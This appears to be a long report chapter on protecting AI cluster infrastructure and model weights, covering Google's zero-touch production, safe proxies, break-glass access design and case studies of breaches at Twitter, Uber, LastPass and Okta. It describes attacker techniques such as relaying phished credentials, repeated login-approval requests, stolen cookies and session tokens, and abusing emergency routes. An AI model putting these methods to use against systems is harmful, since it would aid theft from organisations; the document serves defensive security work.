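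Two of the three scenarios that opened the talk were accidents. In one, an engineer means to shut down a service in a cluster with no users but mistypes the cluster's name. In another, an engineer writes a quick script to reboot some servers and delete old data, but gets a wildcard wrong. The script hits every machine at once because nobody reviewed it and nothing slowed it down. The other scenario involved a malicious engineer, or an attacker with an engineer's credentials. Zero-touch production treats all three as one problem because the same powers make each possible.

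### Limits on the automation

A program that can change every server can also damage them all. *The Evolution of Automation at Google*, a book chapter by Google about its own history, gives an example. Engineers had configured a multi-petabyte database cluster not to use the first disk in each machine. A year later, an automated system treated the unused first disks as a sign that the machines had no storage configured and were safe to wipe. It erased the whole cluster's data at once, though Google had other live copies.

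Czapiński and Wolafka described three limits on such systems. One of these, authority delegation, gives each automated system power over only the resources it needs. Google had already moved in this direction when it replaced SSH with small admin servers in much of its automation. With SSH, engineers had needed root on many machines to run their scripts. With the admin servers, an engineer could have permission to install software on a machine without also being able to read its logs. On an AI cluster, a repair service could have permission to reboot nodes but not to read checkpoints.

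Safety checks are the second limit. Before making a change, an automated system requests approval from a separate service. That service can block a request to stop a program that still has user traffic. Because many systems use it, it can also detect when changes from two of them, each reasonable alone, would together reboot a large part of the fleet. During an outage it can freeze all changes.

Rate limiting controls how fast a change spreads. If a faulty rule marks all 768 nodes of a cluster as broken, a limit of ten reboots an hour leaves 758 untouched after the first hour. The limit helps a web service more than a training run, which stops as soon as it loses one node. The safety check matters more for training because it can block the reboot of a node that is running a job.

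### One command through a safe proxy

Some changes still need a person to start them. For these, Google uses safe proxies, services that carry out a limited set of administrative actions on a person's behalf. In a 2020 book, Google describes one called the Tool Proxy, which runs command-line tools for engineers. Google's engineers did most administrative work with these tools, some of which could turn off a server, and adding logs and approvals to every tool would have taken a lot of work.

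Suppose Lind needs to stop a job on node gpu-0412. She types the usual command with the proxy's name and address in front of it. The proxy logs the request and checks its policy, which lets Lind's group use this tool but requires approval to stop a job. It then sends the request to an approval service and waits while the service notifies the people who may approve it. Brandt, who is one of them, reads the command and approves it. The proxy runs the command and returns the output and any errors to Lind, who never gets a shell.

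The servers also have to refuse administrative commands that don't come from the proxy, or engineers could bypass it. Google set its servers to accept such commands only from the proxy, except in emergencies.

The protection this gives depends on the policy. Google's published example lets an administrator run one tool with any options once a lead has approved the command. A stricter policy could let Lind list GPU errors without approval, require approval for a reboot, and exclude every command that reads a program's memory. The proxy can also limit how much data each command returns. With a cap of one megabyte, extracting a 250-gigabyte copy of a model would take 250,000 commands.

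Diagnosis is harder to limit to a fixed list of operations. The June 2026 edition of *How Google protects its production services* describes several replacements for SSH. Teams that used SSH for predictable tasks now have narrow interfaces with a few operations each, which Google prefers because they are the safest and the easiest to audit. Teams that can't predict their commands use a program on the machine that accepts any command, but only from a proxy that a security team runs. An engineer can run a debugging command that isn't in any playbook if another authorized person approves it.

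Most Google staff therefore have no shell on production machines. A few low-level infrastructure teams can still use one, with a colleague's approval, for faults too complex for the proxy. Google had earlier used software to search SSH command logs for malicious behaviour, but it considers detection "inherently reactive" and open to evasion.

### Fourteen engineers and 1,400

Google's case for removing direct access starts with the number of people who have it. In the older arrangement, every engineer who supported a service had full access to it through a group. Czapiński and Wolafka assumed that each site needs two people on call at a time and that each person is on call a third of the time, which requires six people. One spare brings that to seven per site, or 14 across two sites. A hundred services with separate teams would need 1,400 engineers.

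Suppose each engineer has a 0.1 percent chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. The chance that all *n* engineers avoid one is 0.999^*n*, so the chance of at least one major outage is

1 − 0.999^*n*.

For 14 engineers that is just under 1.4 percent. For 1,400 it is more than 75 percent.

The 0.1 percent is an assumption, and the formula treats mistakes as independent, although one confusing tool could mislead many engineers. The same reasoning applies to bribed engineers and stolen accounts, though nobody knows the right probability for either. But when the total risk is small, it is roughly *n* times the risk per person, so halving the number of people with access roughly halves the total risk, whatever the risk per person is. This supports limits such as RAND's cap of 20 people who can copy the weights.

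### What the 13 percent measures

Czapiński and Wolafka also estimated how many outages the policy could affect. They set criteria for outages in scope, applied them to a sample of post-mortems (the reports engineers write after an outage), and extrapolated to all post-mortems. They concluded that zero-touch production could have prevented or mitigated about 13 percent of the outages in scope, and that the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting it.

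Their slides give no sample size or margin of error. The denominator is unclear, because Google's 2020 book describes the same figure as a share of "all Google-evaluated outages", which could be a larger group. The estimate also depends on Google's judgement of what would have happened under different rules. It is reasonable evidence that the policy prevents some accidents at a company with Google's tools.

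The 13 percent figure doesn't directly measure theft. Copying weights causes no outage, so nobody writes a post-mortem, and a sample of post-mortems would miss the thefts that matter most here. Removing shells probably does make theft harder, because an engineer who can't read the weights can't copy them, but that conclusion comes from how the controls work, not from the figure.

### Reviewers, build systems and proxy owners

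Engineers who can't log in to a server can still write the software that runs on it, and a program with access to the weights can copy them. Czapiński and Wolafka pointed out that Google's engineers could originally run any program with any configuration. Google responded with Binary Authorization for Borg, a check in the system that schedules jobs on its servers.

In the sequence Google (2019) describes, a second engineer reviews each code change before it enters the central repository. A build system then turns the code into a program that others can verifiably trace to its source. When someone tries to start the job, the deployment check can refuse it if the code or configuration doesn't meet the required standards. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* explicitly presents this as a defence against insiders. These controls don't replace the safe proxies, because an engineer could still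 shut a job down or roll back to an older, properly reviewed version with a known security flaw.

A dishonest engineer now has to get code past a reviewer. They might add a few lines to the program that saves checkpoints, so that it sends a second copy elsewhere. Code reviewers can be as careless as the people who approve access requests, but they are rarely under pressure to approve an urgent repair. Automated tests can also check the change, and the code stays in the repository, where someone may notice it later. Two engineers working together can still defeat the review if one writes the change and the other approves it.

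Administrators of the build system could insert code after the review, and the deployment check would accept the program if the build system still certified its origin. The check's administrators could turn it off. Both groups need the same scrutiny as people with root access, as do the administrators of a certificate authority.

The engineers who run the proxies also have dangerous access. If one team of 14 runs a proxy for all 100 services, far fewer people have such access than before, but each of them may be able to reach every service. Google's 2020 book lists the proxy as a machine that an adversary could take over, but says the proxy itself gives no high privileges, because it passes on the engineer's identity and runs no request under its own role. An intruder on the proxy could perhaps still wait for someone to approve a command and then run a different one, unless the target server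 verified the approval itself.

### Workload security rings

Reviewed programs may share a machine with less trustworthy ones. Containers on a server normally use the same kernel, so a program that exploits a kernel flaw can become root and read the other containers' memory. *Workload Security Rings* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2023) proposed preventing this by sorting jobs into classes and running each class on its own group of machines. Google's 2026 paper describes four classes, or rings.

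| Ring | Jobs in it | Machines it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Services critical to Google's security, such as identity management | Dedicated foundational machines |
| Sensitive | Jobs that could cause widespread outages or have access to user or customer data | Production machines |
| Hardened | Less critical jobs with verified code, or in a sandbox (a restricted environment) | Production or development machines |
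| Unhardened | All other jobs, including untrusted code | Development machines |

Separate groups of machines waste capacity, because one group can be idle while another is full. Hardened jobs reduce the waste by using spare capacity in either of the two larger groups. They can't start jobs on other machines, so an intruder who takes over a hardened job on a development machine can't use it to move into production.

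Czapiński and Wolafka found that rebalancing machines weekly worked well. Moving a machine means draining, rebooting and sometimes reinstalling it, so that nothing an intruder left behind goes with it. When load rises suddenly, engineers may temporarily let the classes mix, which increases the risk.

A job that serves a valuable model on an AI cluster would belong in the sensitive ring. Keeping its machines separate probably costs more with GPUs than with ordinary servers, because a large training job may need nearly every node at once.

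### The work that people still do

*How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* (Beekley and Bird, 2022) describes the progress of the engineers' own group, in Google's privacy and security team, toward zero-touch production. It lists four ways to make a change, in order of preference. The first is full automation, and the second is a tool that guides a person through a mostly automated process. In the third, a colleague approves one specific command, which the engineer can then run once. The last is emergency access.

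The team began enforcing this order at the start of 2022. Its use of the third route fell by half compared with the year before, and nobody on the team had standing access that they could use alone. The speakers said their experience might not reflect the rest of Google. The figure also measures how often people ran commands by hand, which is only an indirect sign of how easily a dishonest team member could do harm.

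They kept some work manual on purpose. One test before each software release requires someone to press a physical security button, so they built a tool that starts the test and waits for the button press. They also change a few unusual credentials by hand, with a colleague's approval, because automating this would save only a couple of hours a year.

### Unforeseen faults, lost skills and small companies

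Critics of removing shells argue that nobody can write a program to handle a fault that nobody has seen. Beekley and Bird accept this, which is why they keep the two manual routes. An AI agent could do some of the diagnosis, but it would need much the same access as an engineer. Unforeseen faults are a good reason to keep some access for people, but they don't justify giving everyone on the team a permanent root account.

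Automation can also erode the skills that engineers need when it fails. Google's chapter on automation compares this to aviation and industry, where operators who rarely control a system directly lose practice and no longer understand its current state. The manual steps they remember may no longer exist. The chapter recommends regular drills, and Beekley and Bird's team periodically uses its emergency process for practice. Drills keep the procedure familiar but teach less than daily contact with the machines. Google found that SSH was valuable for learning how the layers of its systems fit together.

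The objection about cost is strongest for small companies. McCarthy calls zero-touch production a good long-term goal for cloud access but "rarely your highest ROI for security". He would let every engineer have full administrator access until a company has 10 to 20 engineers, unless it is in a sensitive sector. He would introduce standing roles with different levels of access by about 50 engineers, and just-in-time grants by about 500. Google argues, however, that smaller organizations should automate sooner than the time saved alone would justify, because a program also performs a task the same way every time.

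Headcount is a poor guide to whether an AI company needs zero-touch production, since a laboratory with 50 engineers may have weights that a foreign intelligence service wants. Such a laboratory doesn't need to copy Google's whole system. McCarthy's slides suggest, apparently as a rule of thumb, that engineers don't need an interactive session 95 percent of the time, so a few checked commands for draining, testing and rebooting nodes could replace many logins. Keeping those commands working as the cluster changes is probably more work than writing them.

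A company may also use the term "zero-touch production" without achieving what it describes. This Time Self-Hosted's *Production Untouched by Human Hands*, an essay by an engineer who worked on such projects at a large technology company, calls zero-touch production mostly an aspiration. The engineer admits using the label to win management's support for an automation project. The essay still defends the goal, because two people who follow the same instructions can get different results, as happened in one case when a computer's language settings used a decimal comma instead of a point.

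Measurements make the "zero-touch" label harder to misuse. Czapiński and Wolafka recommended tracking how many people belong to groups with production access, how often engineers use emergency procedures when there is no emergency, and how often safety checks block a change. McCarthy would also track repair times and the use of emergency access, since both could rise if a company removed shells before it had good replacements.

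### Where research clusters resist automation

Google has gradually extended its strictest controls. In June 2024, it wrote that it applied them to "many other" production services besides the foundational ones. In the 2026 edition, it wrote "most" and added that a risk register lists the exceptions. The services named in both editions, including databases and Borg, are mature products. A research cluster changes much faster, as engineers install new GPUs and researchers alter the training software.

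The closest parallel in Google's own history is the period when its storage and computing systems were new and changed every week. Preparing a cluster for use took six weeks or more, and dozens of teams owned tens of thousands of lines of scripts for the job. To speed this up, many of those teams had one specialist team run their scripts. The scripts then fell out of date, because the systems they worked on changed more than a thousand times a day and the people running the scripts no longer knew those systems well. The owners also had less reason to make their systems easy to automate. Google recovered by making each service's owners responsible for its automation again. On a GPU cluster, the team that introduces a new network card would also maintain the program that repairs it.

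Operators of GPU clusters have automated much of their routine repair work, and Reflection's software handled most failures in the later phase of training. Repairs are hard to automate when software can't detect the fault, as with Reflection's silent network-card failures. Repair counts also don't show how often engineers logged in just to find out what had gone wrong.

Engineers need to log in to new hardware because nobody yet knows how it fails. Google still gives its development teams shells on test machines that are used to qualify new hardware and run no production services. The operator of an AI cluster could do the same with new GPU nodes, as long as those nodes had no permission to fetch real weights and the operator reinstalled them before they joined the main cluster.

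Research code is a harder problem. Czapiński and Wolafka wrote in 2023 that Binary Authorization greatly slows early development and experiments, such as tuning a machine-learning model. They concluded that some jobs will always run without it. Google's 2026 paper likewise allows experiments with no sensitive data to run on development machines. At an AI laboratory, however, an experiment on the newest model needs that model's weights, so the job's data places it in the sensitive ring even though its code belongs in the unhardened one.

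A laboratory could have researchers test new code on smaller models first and require review before the code runs on the most valuable one. It could also keep the weights inside a service that offers a fixed set of operations, such as fine-tuning on a given dataset, and doesn't let researchers' programs read the weights. Both measures would slow research, and the second would rule out experiments that change the model's internal design.

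Debugging creates a similar conflict. Google disables core dumps, which are copies of a crashed program's memory, to protect secrets such as root access keys, although this makes faults harder to diagnose. A core dump from a training program could contain the weights, but it may also be the best evidence of why the program crashed. Engineers can reproduce some crashes on test nodes with a small model, but if a crash appears only when the full model runs on thousands of GPUs, somebody has to examine machines that hold the real weights.

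## Break-glass access when the normal route fails

Google's zero-touch rules allow people an emergency route to production because the services that check and approve ordinary access can fail. Engineers call this break-glass access, after fire alarms behind a pane of glass. The Department for Work and Pensions treats it as a last resort, but Google Cloud recommends setting it up before any other measure for keeping access during an outage.

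### Circular dependencies

Suppose Lind's company runs its approval service on the same Kubernetes cluster that the service protects. If the control plane fails, the approval service stops too, and Lind faces a circular dependency. She needs root to repair the control plane, but the service that grants root won't start until the control plane is working again.

Real loops are often longer. The gateway may need the identity provider, which needs a database, which needs the Domain Name System (DNS), the service that translates server names into network addresses. The DNS servers may be machines that engineers can reach only through the gateway. Such a loop does no harm while everything is running, so it can go unnoticed for years. Operators can look for loops by listing what each access service needs to start, then what those things need, and checking whether any chain leads back to its beginning.

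### Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021

Facebook's data centers exchange traffic over the backbone, the company's private fibre network. According to Facebook (2021), someone doing routine maintenance ran a command meant to check how much backbone capacity was available, and the command disconnected every data center. Facebook's tool for auditing such commands should have stopped it, but the tool had a bug. The company declined to tell Communications of the ACM anything more about the tool, so outsiders can't judge how easy the bug would have been to find.

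The disconnection then triggered another failure. Facebook had set up its DNS servers to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centers, since that normally meant a bad connection. This time, they all lost contact at once and withdrew. The servers kept running, but nobody could reach them, and many of the internal tools engineers used to investigate outages stopped working without DNS.

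Facebook's engineers couldn't connect to the data centers over the normal network or the separate out-of-band management network. The company doesn't explain why both failed. It sent people to the buildings, where strict physical security slowed them down, and the routers and other hardware were difficult to modify even with physical access. The engineers could confirm the cause and restore the backbone only after getting through these controls. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a talk by a Meta engineer.

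Facebook concluded that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That may be right, but the company didn't quantify the security benefit or say how much of the six-hour outage the security measures accounted for. AI cluster operators can learn from the outage that a separate management network is useful in an emergency only if it still works when the main network, DNS and the login system are all down.

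### Cloudflare's lockouts in 2025

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had two global outages in late 2025. The first, on 18 November, lasted about two hours and ten minutes. The second, on 5 December, affected 28 percent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. In both cases, a faulty configuration change reached the whole network within seconds. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's own security systems then kept staff from the tools they needed to fix the problem, and circular dependencies slowed some of the work.

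Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, went down during the November outage. Cloudflare's login page used Turnstile, so customers who weren't already logged in and had no access token for automated tools couldn't change their settings to work around the outage.

Staff were locked out because Cloudflare protects its infrastructure with its own access products, so a network failure can also block the access needed to repair it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), a follow-up published in May, announced that the repair programme was complete. Before the programme, only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, and those routes reached few tools. Cloudflare has since built backup authorization for 18 key services and made emergency access more widely available.

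*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's 2020 book, by contrast recommends restricting break-glass access heavily, in general to the reliability engineers responsible for the system. An operator can partly reconcile the two positions by letting many people use a narrow emergency tool, such as one that restores the last working configuration, and very few people open a root shell. Cloudflare used a narrow break-glass mechanism of this kind in October 2023, when a fault in its deployment tool sent traffic to the wrong place. Its engineers used the mechanism to edit the routes by hand 21 minutes after traffic began to fail at scale.

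### Giving up one check at a time

Most failures disable only part of the access system, so the operator can keep using the rest. Czapiński and Wolafka describe different fallbacks for three failures involving Google's safe proxies.

| What has failed | First response | Further fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The approval service | Call the engineers who run it | Ask to act without approval and give a reason, which should probably alert the security team |
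| A service the proxy needs | Call that service's engineers, or use its own emergency route | Have the proxy's engineers switch it to an emergency mode, such as storing audit logs locally |
| The proxy itself | Request temporary membership of the groups with direct access to production | None listed |

If the approval service fails, Brandt can't check Lind's command, but the proxy can still restrict Lind to certain tools, limit the data they return and log what she does. If the proxy stores its logs locally, she still has no shell, but the logs are easier to tamper with until the proxy can send them elsewhere. Temporary group membership gives up much more protection because it restores the direct access that the proxy replaced. It also works only if the group directory is available. If the identity provider or the whole network is down, all of these fallbacks may fail, and the operator needs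 credentials that don't depend on either.

### Opening the sealed credentials

To recover from a lockout, the operator needs only a few emergency accounts on the machines that run the identity provider, the gateway, DNS, the approval service and the certificate authority. Once those services work, engineers can repair everything else by the normal route, so none of the emergency accounts needs direct access to GPU nodes or checkpoint servers.

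Each break-glass account should have a hardware key sealed in a numbered envelope in a safe, with a spare at another site. The credentials can't come from single sign-on, which may be the service that has failed. Their lifetime is harder to choose. Google calls short-lived credentials a "time bomb" in an outage that outlasts them, and notes that even with scheduled renewal, the outage may begin just before they expire. Long-lived credentials avoid this problem but are more dangerous if stolen.

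One option is an offline certificate authority. The operator keeps a signing device in the safe, never connects it to a network, and configures the servers in advance to trust its public key. When an outage begins, the device signs a certificate for the sealed hardware key, valid for perhaps four hours. If the outage lasts longer, the same people can sign another. Nothing in the envelope works on a server without a valid certificate, so a thief would have to steal the hardware key and also use the signing device.

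If there is no network, someone has to go to the server and log in at its local console with a password from the same safe. Barrett and colleagues recommend that emergency access bypassing an identity-aware proxy should work only from designated "panic rooms" with extra physical security. They acknowledge the irony that this access relies on network location, which the system was built to distrust.

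Two people should have to agree before anyone can use the signing device. Oracle engineers describe a software version, in which a file holds the emergency key under two layers of encryption and a different person knows the password to each layer. In an outage, the two people bring a backup of the file to a secure physical or virtual room and unlock it together. If each can be reached 90 percent of the time, however, the chance of reaching both is only 81 percent. With Shamir's method, the operator could give shares to five people and require any two. The chance of reaching at least two is then

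1 − 0.1⁵ − 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 99.95 percent.

This assumes their absences are independent, which is optimistic if the outage has also disabled the company's phones or chat. Under this arrangement, ten pairs of people could collude instead of one.

Opening the safe should set off an alarm that neither person can silence. A sensor on the door can alert the security team over a mobile network, and each server can send an alert by a separate path before it opens the shell, because a user with root could suppress one sent later. The session record is less reliable, since the log server may be down and a user with root can edit a local copy. Brandt should therefore sit with Lind throughout the session, which is manageable a few times a year.

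When the certificate expires, the operator ends any open session and replaces the hardware keys, passwords and seals. Someone has to remember to do this, because the Department for Work and Pensions exempts break-glass accounts from its rule that passwords on built-in accounts must change automatically. The machines also need checking, since someone with root access could have left a backdoor. Google says a program on its servers compares every file with the version that should be there and repairs any difference. Reinstalling the machine is safer if possible, because someone with root access could have altered that program too.

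Finally, somebody reviews what happened. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a team go through the past week's break-glass events at its regular meeting, because teammates are well placed to notice when a colleague repeatedly opens something they don't need. They give the search for outside attackers to a separate central team, because an attacker may do only one or two odd things in each team's systems. A week is too long to wait for events that could lead to the weights, so an operator could require a first review of those by the next working day.

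### Practice with the login system switched off

In September 2012, Google's internal password manager failed when thousands of employees looked up a new WiFi password for the company's buses. The service had run for five years without an outage, so the engineer on call had no experience of repairing it, according to *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). Emergency access has the same problem, because people get less practice using it when the normal route rarely fails.

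Google warns that break-glass tools may fail more because of people than technology, since responders have to use unfamiliar software under stress. It advises making emergency tools as similar as possible to everyday ones, and it added an emergency mode to the browser extensions its staff already used for remote access. It also recommends limiting how long each person can go without a practice exercise, and giving responders a way to talk when the company's chat service is down.

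Drills have to cover the failures that would lock administrators out. Facebook regularly practised taking whole regions offline, and credited these drills with helping it restart its services safely in 2021. But it had never simulated losing its backbone, the failure that locked its engineers out. On an AI cluster, a useful drill would block the identity provider, DNS and the gateway for the people taking part, then time how long they take to get a working command line. Cloudflare practised its new emergency procedures with more than 200 people in a company-wide engineering exercise on 7 April 2026.

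Regular drills also catch accounts that have stopped working. The Department for Work and Pensions requires organizations to suspend any privileged account that has been dormant for four weeks, and makes no exception for break-glass accounts. An operator who automated this rule without adding an exception could disable the emergency accounts four weeks after creating them.

### The route an intruder would want

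An intruder who can use the emergency route doesn't need to defeat the approval service, the proxy or the short-lived certificates. Google warns against special accounts that bypass the normal means of revoking access because they are very attractive targets. A physical safe protects well against someone working from a stolen laptop in another country, but less well against two dishonest custodians.

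The graded fallbacks are easier to abuse, because an intruder may be able to cause the failure that activates them. Someone with Lind's account who could overload the approval service would need only a plausible reason instead of Brandt's agreement. The security team should confirm the outage with its own monitoring before accepting a request to act alone, and treat an unexplained failure of the approval service as a possible attack.

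Someone also has to respond to an alarm in time, and a thief could copy the weights over a fast network within minutes. This is a good reason to have no emergency fallback for reading weights. A request to copy a checkpoint can wait until the approval service is back, unlike a request to restart DNS. Even without that fallback, a person with emergency access to the certificate authority could issue themselves a certificate for the checkpoint servers. A second certificate authority for those servers, which the emergency accounts can't reach, would prevent this.

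### Emergency access when there is no emergency

Honest engineers can weaken this control as much as intruders can. If approval takes 20 minutes and break-glass access takes two, people under pressure will find reasons to call their work urgent. IBM's *What is just-in-time access?* recommends heavy logging, tight time limits and real-time alerts to keep the emergency route from becoming a permanent back door. But alerts lose much of their value once the route is in routine use. If a team uses it only for two real outages a year, the security team can investigate both alerts thoroughly. If the same team also uses it four times a week for convenience, the security team gets 210 alerts a year, and an alert caused by an intruder would look like the rest.

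Czapiński and Wolafka propose tracking how often engineers use emergency procedures without an emergency. This measure is useful because it is easier to interpret than the total number of uses, which rises in a year with many outages even if everyone follows the rules. Non-emergency use means that engineers had a normal route and avoided it, perhaps because approvals were slow or the approved tools couldn't do the task. Barrett and colleagues likewise treat a task that requires break-glass access as a sign that engineers need a safer tool for it.

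The person who used the route shouldn't decide whether it was an emergency. A reviewer can compare each use with the incident record and check whether the normal route was working at the time. Some cases will still be arguable. In IBM's example of a proper use, a system fails overnight and the work can't wait for an approver. The approval software may be working, but nobody is awake to approve the request. If that happens every weekend, the company needs another approver on the rota. Operators should count drills separately, because otherwise running more of them would make their record look worse.

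Companies that run servers rarely if ever publish this rate. The available figures come from hospitals, where staff can often authorize themselves to open a patient's record in an emergency. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45 percent of users, had opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records this way. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined one hospital's access logs and found that staff used emergency access too often and too widely for it to count as an exception.

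These figures show how common an emergency route can become when people can open it themselves and their normal permissions don't fit their work. They don't give a likely rate for an AI cluster, because they include justified uses, and a nurse with an unexpected patient has a better reason to use emergency access than an engineer with a slow approver.

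## Breaches that came through the administrators' own tools

Support consoles, password vaults and sign-on services each let a small group of people reset passwords or open sessions on other people's machines. These tools are in use every day, so intruders who abuse them can get round the normal checks without waiting for an emergency. Since 2020, this has happened at Twitter, Uber, LastPass, Okta and BeyondTrust, the last three of which sell access tools themselves. As far as anyone has reported, none of these intruders was after model weights, but AI clusters depend on the same kinds of tools.

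### Twitter's support console, July 2020

Twitter's support staff had internal tools for managing user accounts. On 15 July 2020, attackers phoned employees, claimed to work in the company's IT department and sent them to a fake login page. New York's financial regulator investigated because the victims included cryptocurrency firms it supervised, and Cooley (2020) summarizes its findings in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial*. When an employee typed a password into the fake page, the attackers entered it on the real one. The real system then sent the employee a request to confirm the login, and some employees responded because they thought they were logging in themselves. Four employees gave away their credentials.

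Some of the employees the attackers deceived had no permission to manage accounts. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) explains that the attackers used these employees' logins to study the company's internal processes, then went after colleagues who did have permission. They targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the data of seven. They got into the 45 by using the support tool to start password resets. From accounts such as Barack Obama's and Jeff Bezos's, they promised to send back double any bitcoin they received, and stole more than $118,000.

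The scam was publicly visible, and Twitter noticed it the same day. Some employees had also reported suspicious calls, according to CPO Magazine's *July Twitter Hack Began With Stolen VPN Credentials*. Afterwards Twitter restricted its staff's access to the tools so tightly that it had to answer support requests more slowly and suspend the feature that lets users download their data.

Hardware security keys would probably have stopped the logins. The browser includes the website's address in the login message that the key signs, so a signature made for the fake page doesn't work on the real one. Passwords and phone-tap approvals lack this protection, so an attacker can relay them. The regulator faulted Twitter's access controls and monitoring, and noted that the company had no chief information security officer. In response to similar criticism, Twitter said that it strictly limited access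 to the tools. Both could be right, because the attackers needed only a few of the people with access. If the tool had required a second employee to approve resets for accounts with millions of followers, deceiving one employee would not have been enough to reset those accounts.

### Uber's contractor and the script on the network share

In September 2022 an attacker got into Uber with a contractor's password. Uber's *Security update* (2022) suggests that the attacker probably bought the password from criminals after malware infected the contractor's personal device. Uber's system asked the contractor to approve each login attempt. The contractor didn't approve the early requests, but the attacker kept trying until the contractor accepted one.

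Persistence works because the attacker needs only one mistake. If a tired or distracted person accepts one false request in 50, the chance that they accept at least one of *n* is 1 − 0.98^*n*, which reaches about half after 35 requests. Limiting failed attempts helps, as does making the user type in a number from the login screen, which the contractor wouldn't have seen. Attackers who phone the victim, as Twitter's did, can read the number out, but a hardware key defeats both repeated requests and phone calls.

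The attacker moved from the contractor's account to those of several employees, and gained elevated permissions in tools that included Slack and Google's office software. KPMG's *Lessons to learn from the Uber security breach* (2022) says that a shared network folder held scripts containing privileged administrators' credentials, and that the attacker posted screenshots of Uber's Amazon and Google cloud accounts, its sign-on service and a security console. Press reports at the time, which drew on the attacker's claims, said that the credentials gave access to Uber's PAM system. That would explain the range of the screenshots, but Uber's description of the breach doesn't mention a script, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

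Uber credits its monitoring with identifying the problem quickly. However, the attacker also announced the breach on a company-wide Slack channel and made some internal websites show employees a graphic image, so we can infer little from the case about how soon Uber would have caught someone who kept quiet, as a thief of model weights would. Four days after disclosing the incident, with its investigation still open, Uber had found no sign that the attacker had reached the systems behind its apps or its databases of sensitive user information, but the attacker had downloaded internal Slack messages and information from a finance tool.

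If the script did hold the PAM system's password, Uber's vault failed because that password was exposed, not because of its encryption. Requiring a hardware key to administer the vault would have made the password useless on its own.

### LastPass and one engineer's home computer

A month before the Uber breach, an intruder began attacking LastPass, which sells a password manager. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later fined the company £1,228,283, after first proposing £2,696,745. ICO's *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025) describes in unusual detail how an intruder can collect an administrator's credentials one at a time.

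LastPass kept backups of its customer database in Amazon's cloud storage. Reading them required three secrets, which the company had deliberately kept apart.

| Secret | Where LastPass kept it | How the intruder got it |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the backups, itself encrypted | A source code repository | Through a software developer's work laptop |
| The key that decrypts it | The work password vaults of four senior engineers | Through one engineer's home computer |
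| An access key for Amazon's storage | Outside the source code; the same engineer's vault held a copy | Through the same home computer |

The intruder first took over the developer's laptop and used it to copy 14 of about 200 source code repositories. On 11 August 2022, an Amazon security service raised an alert when someone used the developer's account to attempt a permissions change that the account was not authorized to make. LastPass opened an investigation the next day and hired outside specialists the day after that.

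On 12 August the intruder broke into the home computer of a senior engineer in the United States. The engineer was running an old version of Plex, a program for streaming films at home, with a flaw that was already public. The intruder used it to install software that recorded keystrokes, and so learned the engineer's master password. LastPass let its staff link their personal and work vaults so that one password opened both. It also required a second factor, but the intruder got round that with a stolen cookie, a small file that marked the engineer's browser as one that had already passed the check. (ICO uses the singular "threat actor" throughout but cautions that the two break-ins could have been the work of different people.)

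Between 16 and 18 August, LastPass replaced the Amazon access keys as a precaution after the first break-in. This did little good because LastPass didn't know that the engineer's computer had been compromised, and the new keys went into a vault that an intruder could open. The intruder opened the engineer's vault on 19, 20 and 22 August, and used stolen keys to copy the backups between 19 August and 22 September.

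Amazon's service raised further alerts on 15 and 22 October, more than three weeks after the copying had ended. LastPass had recently separated from a sister company, and the mailing list for such alerts still included only one LastPass engineer. Everyone else on it worked for the sister company, and nobody was sure who should investigate. The security team didn't hear about the alerts until 2 November, 75 days after the copying began. The intruder had taken personal data on 1,631,410 customers in the UK alone.

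The ICO's findings of infringement concern the personal devices and the linked vaults. LastPass banned the linking in May 2023 and finished giving all employees company-owned mobile devices at the end of 2024. A dedicated workstation of the kind the NCSC and ETSI recommend would not have had Plex on it. LastPass's division of its secrets was also weak. It had separated the three by location, but one engineer's vault contained two of them, and the third was in code that many developers could read. If opening the backups had required two of the four engineers, one infected computer would not have been enough.

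LastPass limited the damage by encrypting each customer's stored passwords with a key derived from that customer's master password, which the company never has. The passwords in the stolen backups were therefore encrypted, though the addresses of the websites they belonged to were readable. The ICO saw no evidence that the intruder had decrypted any customer's vault. But someone with a copy can guess master passwords for as long as they like, without a server to lock them out. Each guess took 100,100 rounds of hashing under the default setting in 2022. LastPass has since raised the default to 600,000, which makes guessing about six times slower for anything stolen in future but not for copies already taken.

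### Session tokens in Okta's support files

Okta runs a sign-on service that many companies use to log staff in to their other systems. When a customer's administrator reports a fault, Okta's support staff may ask for a HAR file, a recording of the traffic between the administrator's browser and a website. The file can include a session token, a string of characters that a website gives a browser after a successful login. The browser sends the token with every request, and the website treats whoever sends it as the person who logged in. Anyone who copies a token that is still valid can therefore get in without the password or the second factor.

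*Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), by Okta's then chief security officer, describes how an intruder had access to support files from 134 customers from 28 September to 17 October 2023. The intruder used a service account, which is an account for software instead of a person. An employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the browser had saved the service account's username and password to that profile. Okta thinks the intruder most likely got them by compromising the employee's Google account or personal device. The intruder used tokens from the files to take over the Okta sessions of five customers.

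1Password, a customer that makes a password manager, reported suspicious activity to Okta on 29 September, the day after the intrusion began and before Okta had noticed it. BeyondTrust, which sells PAM systems, did the same on 2 October. Okta initially suspected malware or phishing at 1Password and did not disable the service account until 17 October, 18 days after the first report.

Much of the delay came from how Okta searched its logs. When someone opened a file from a support case, the system recorded one type of event. The intruder went directly to a list of files, which produced another type with a different identifier. Okta was checking access to cases, so for 14 days it missed the downloads even though they were in its logs. It found them after BeyondTrust gave it an IP address the intruder had used. The logs Okta received also left out the intruder's last hours of activity, and a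 second query found more stolen files.

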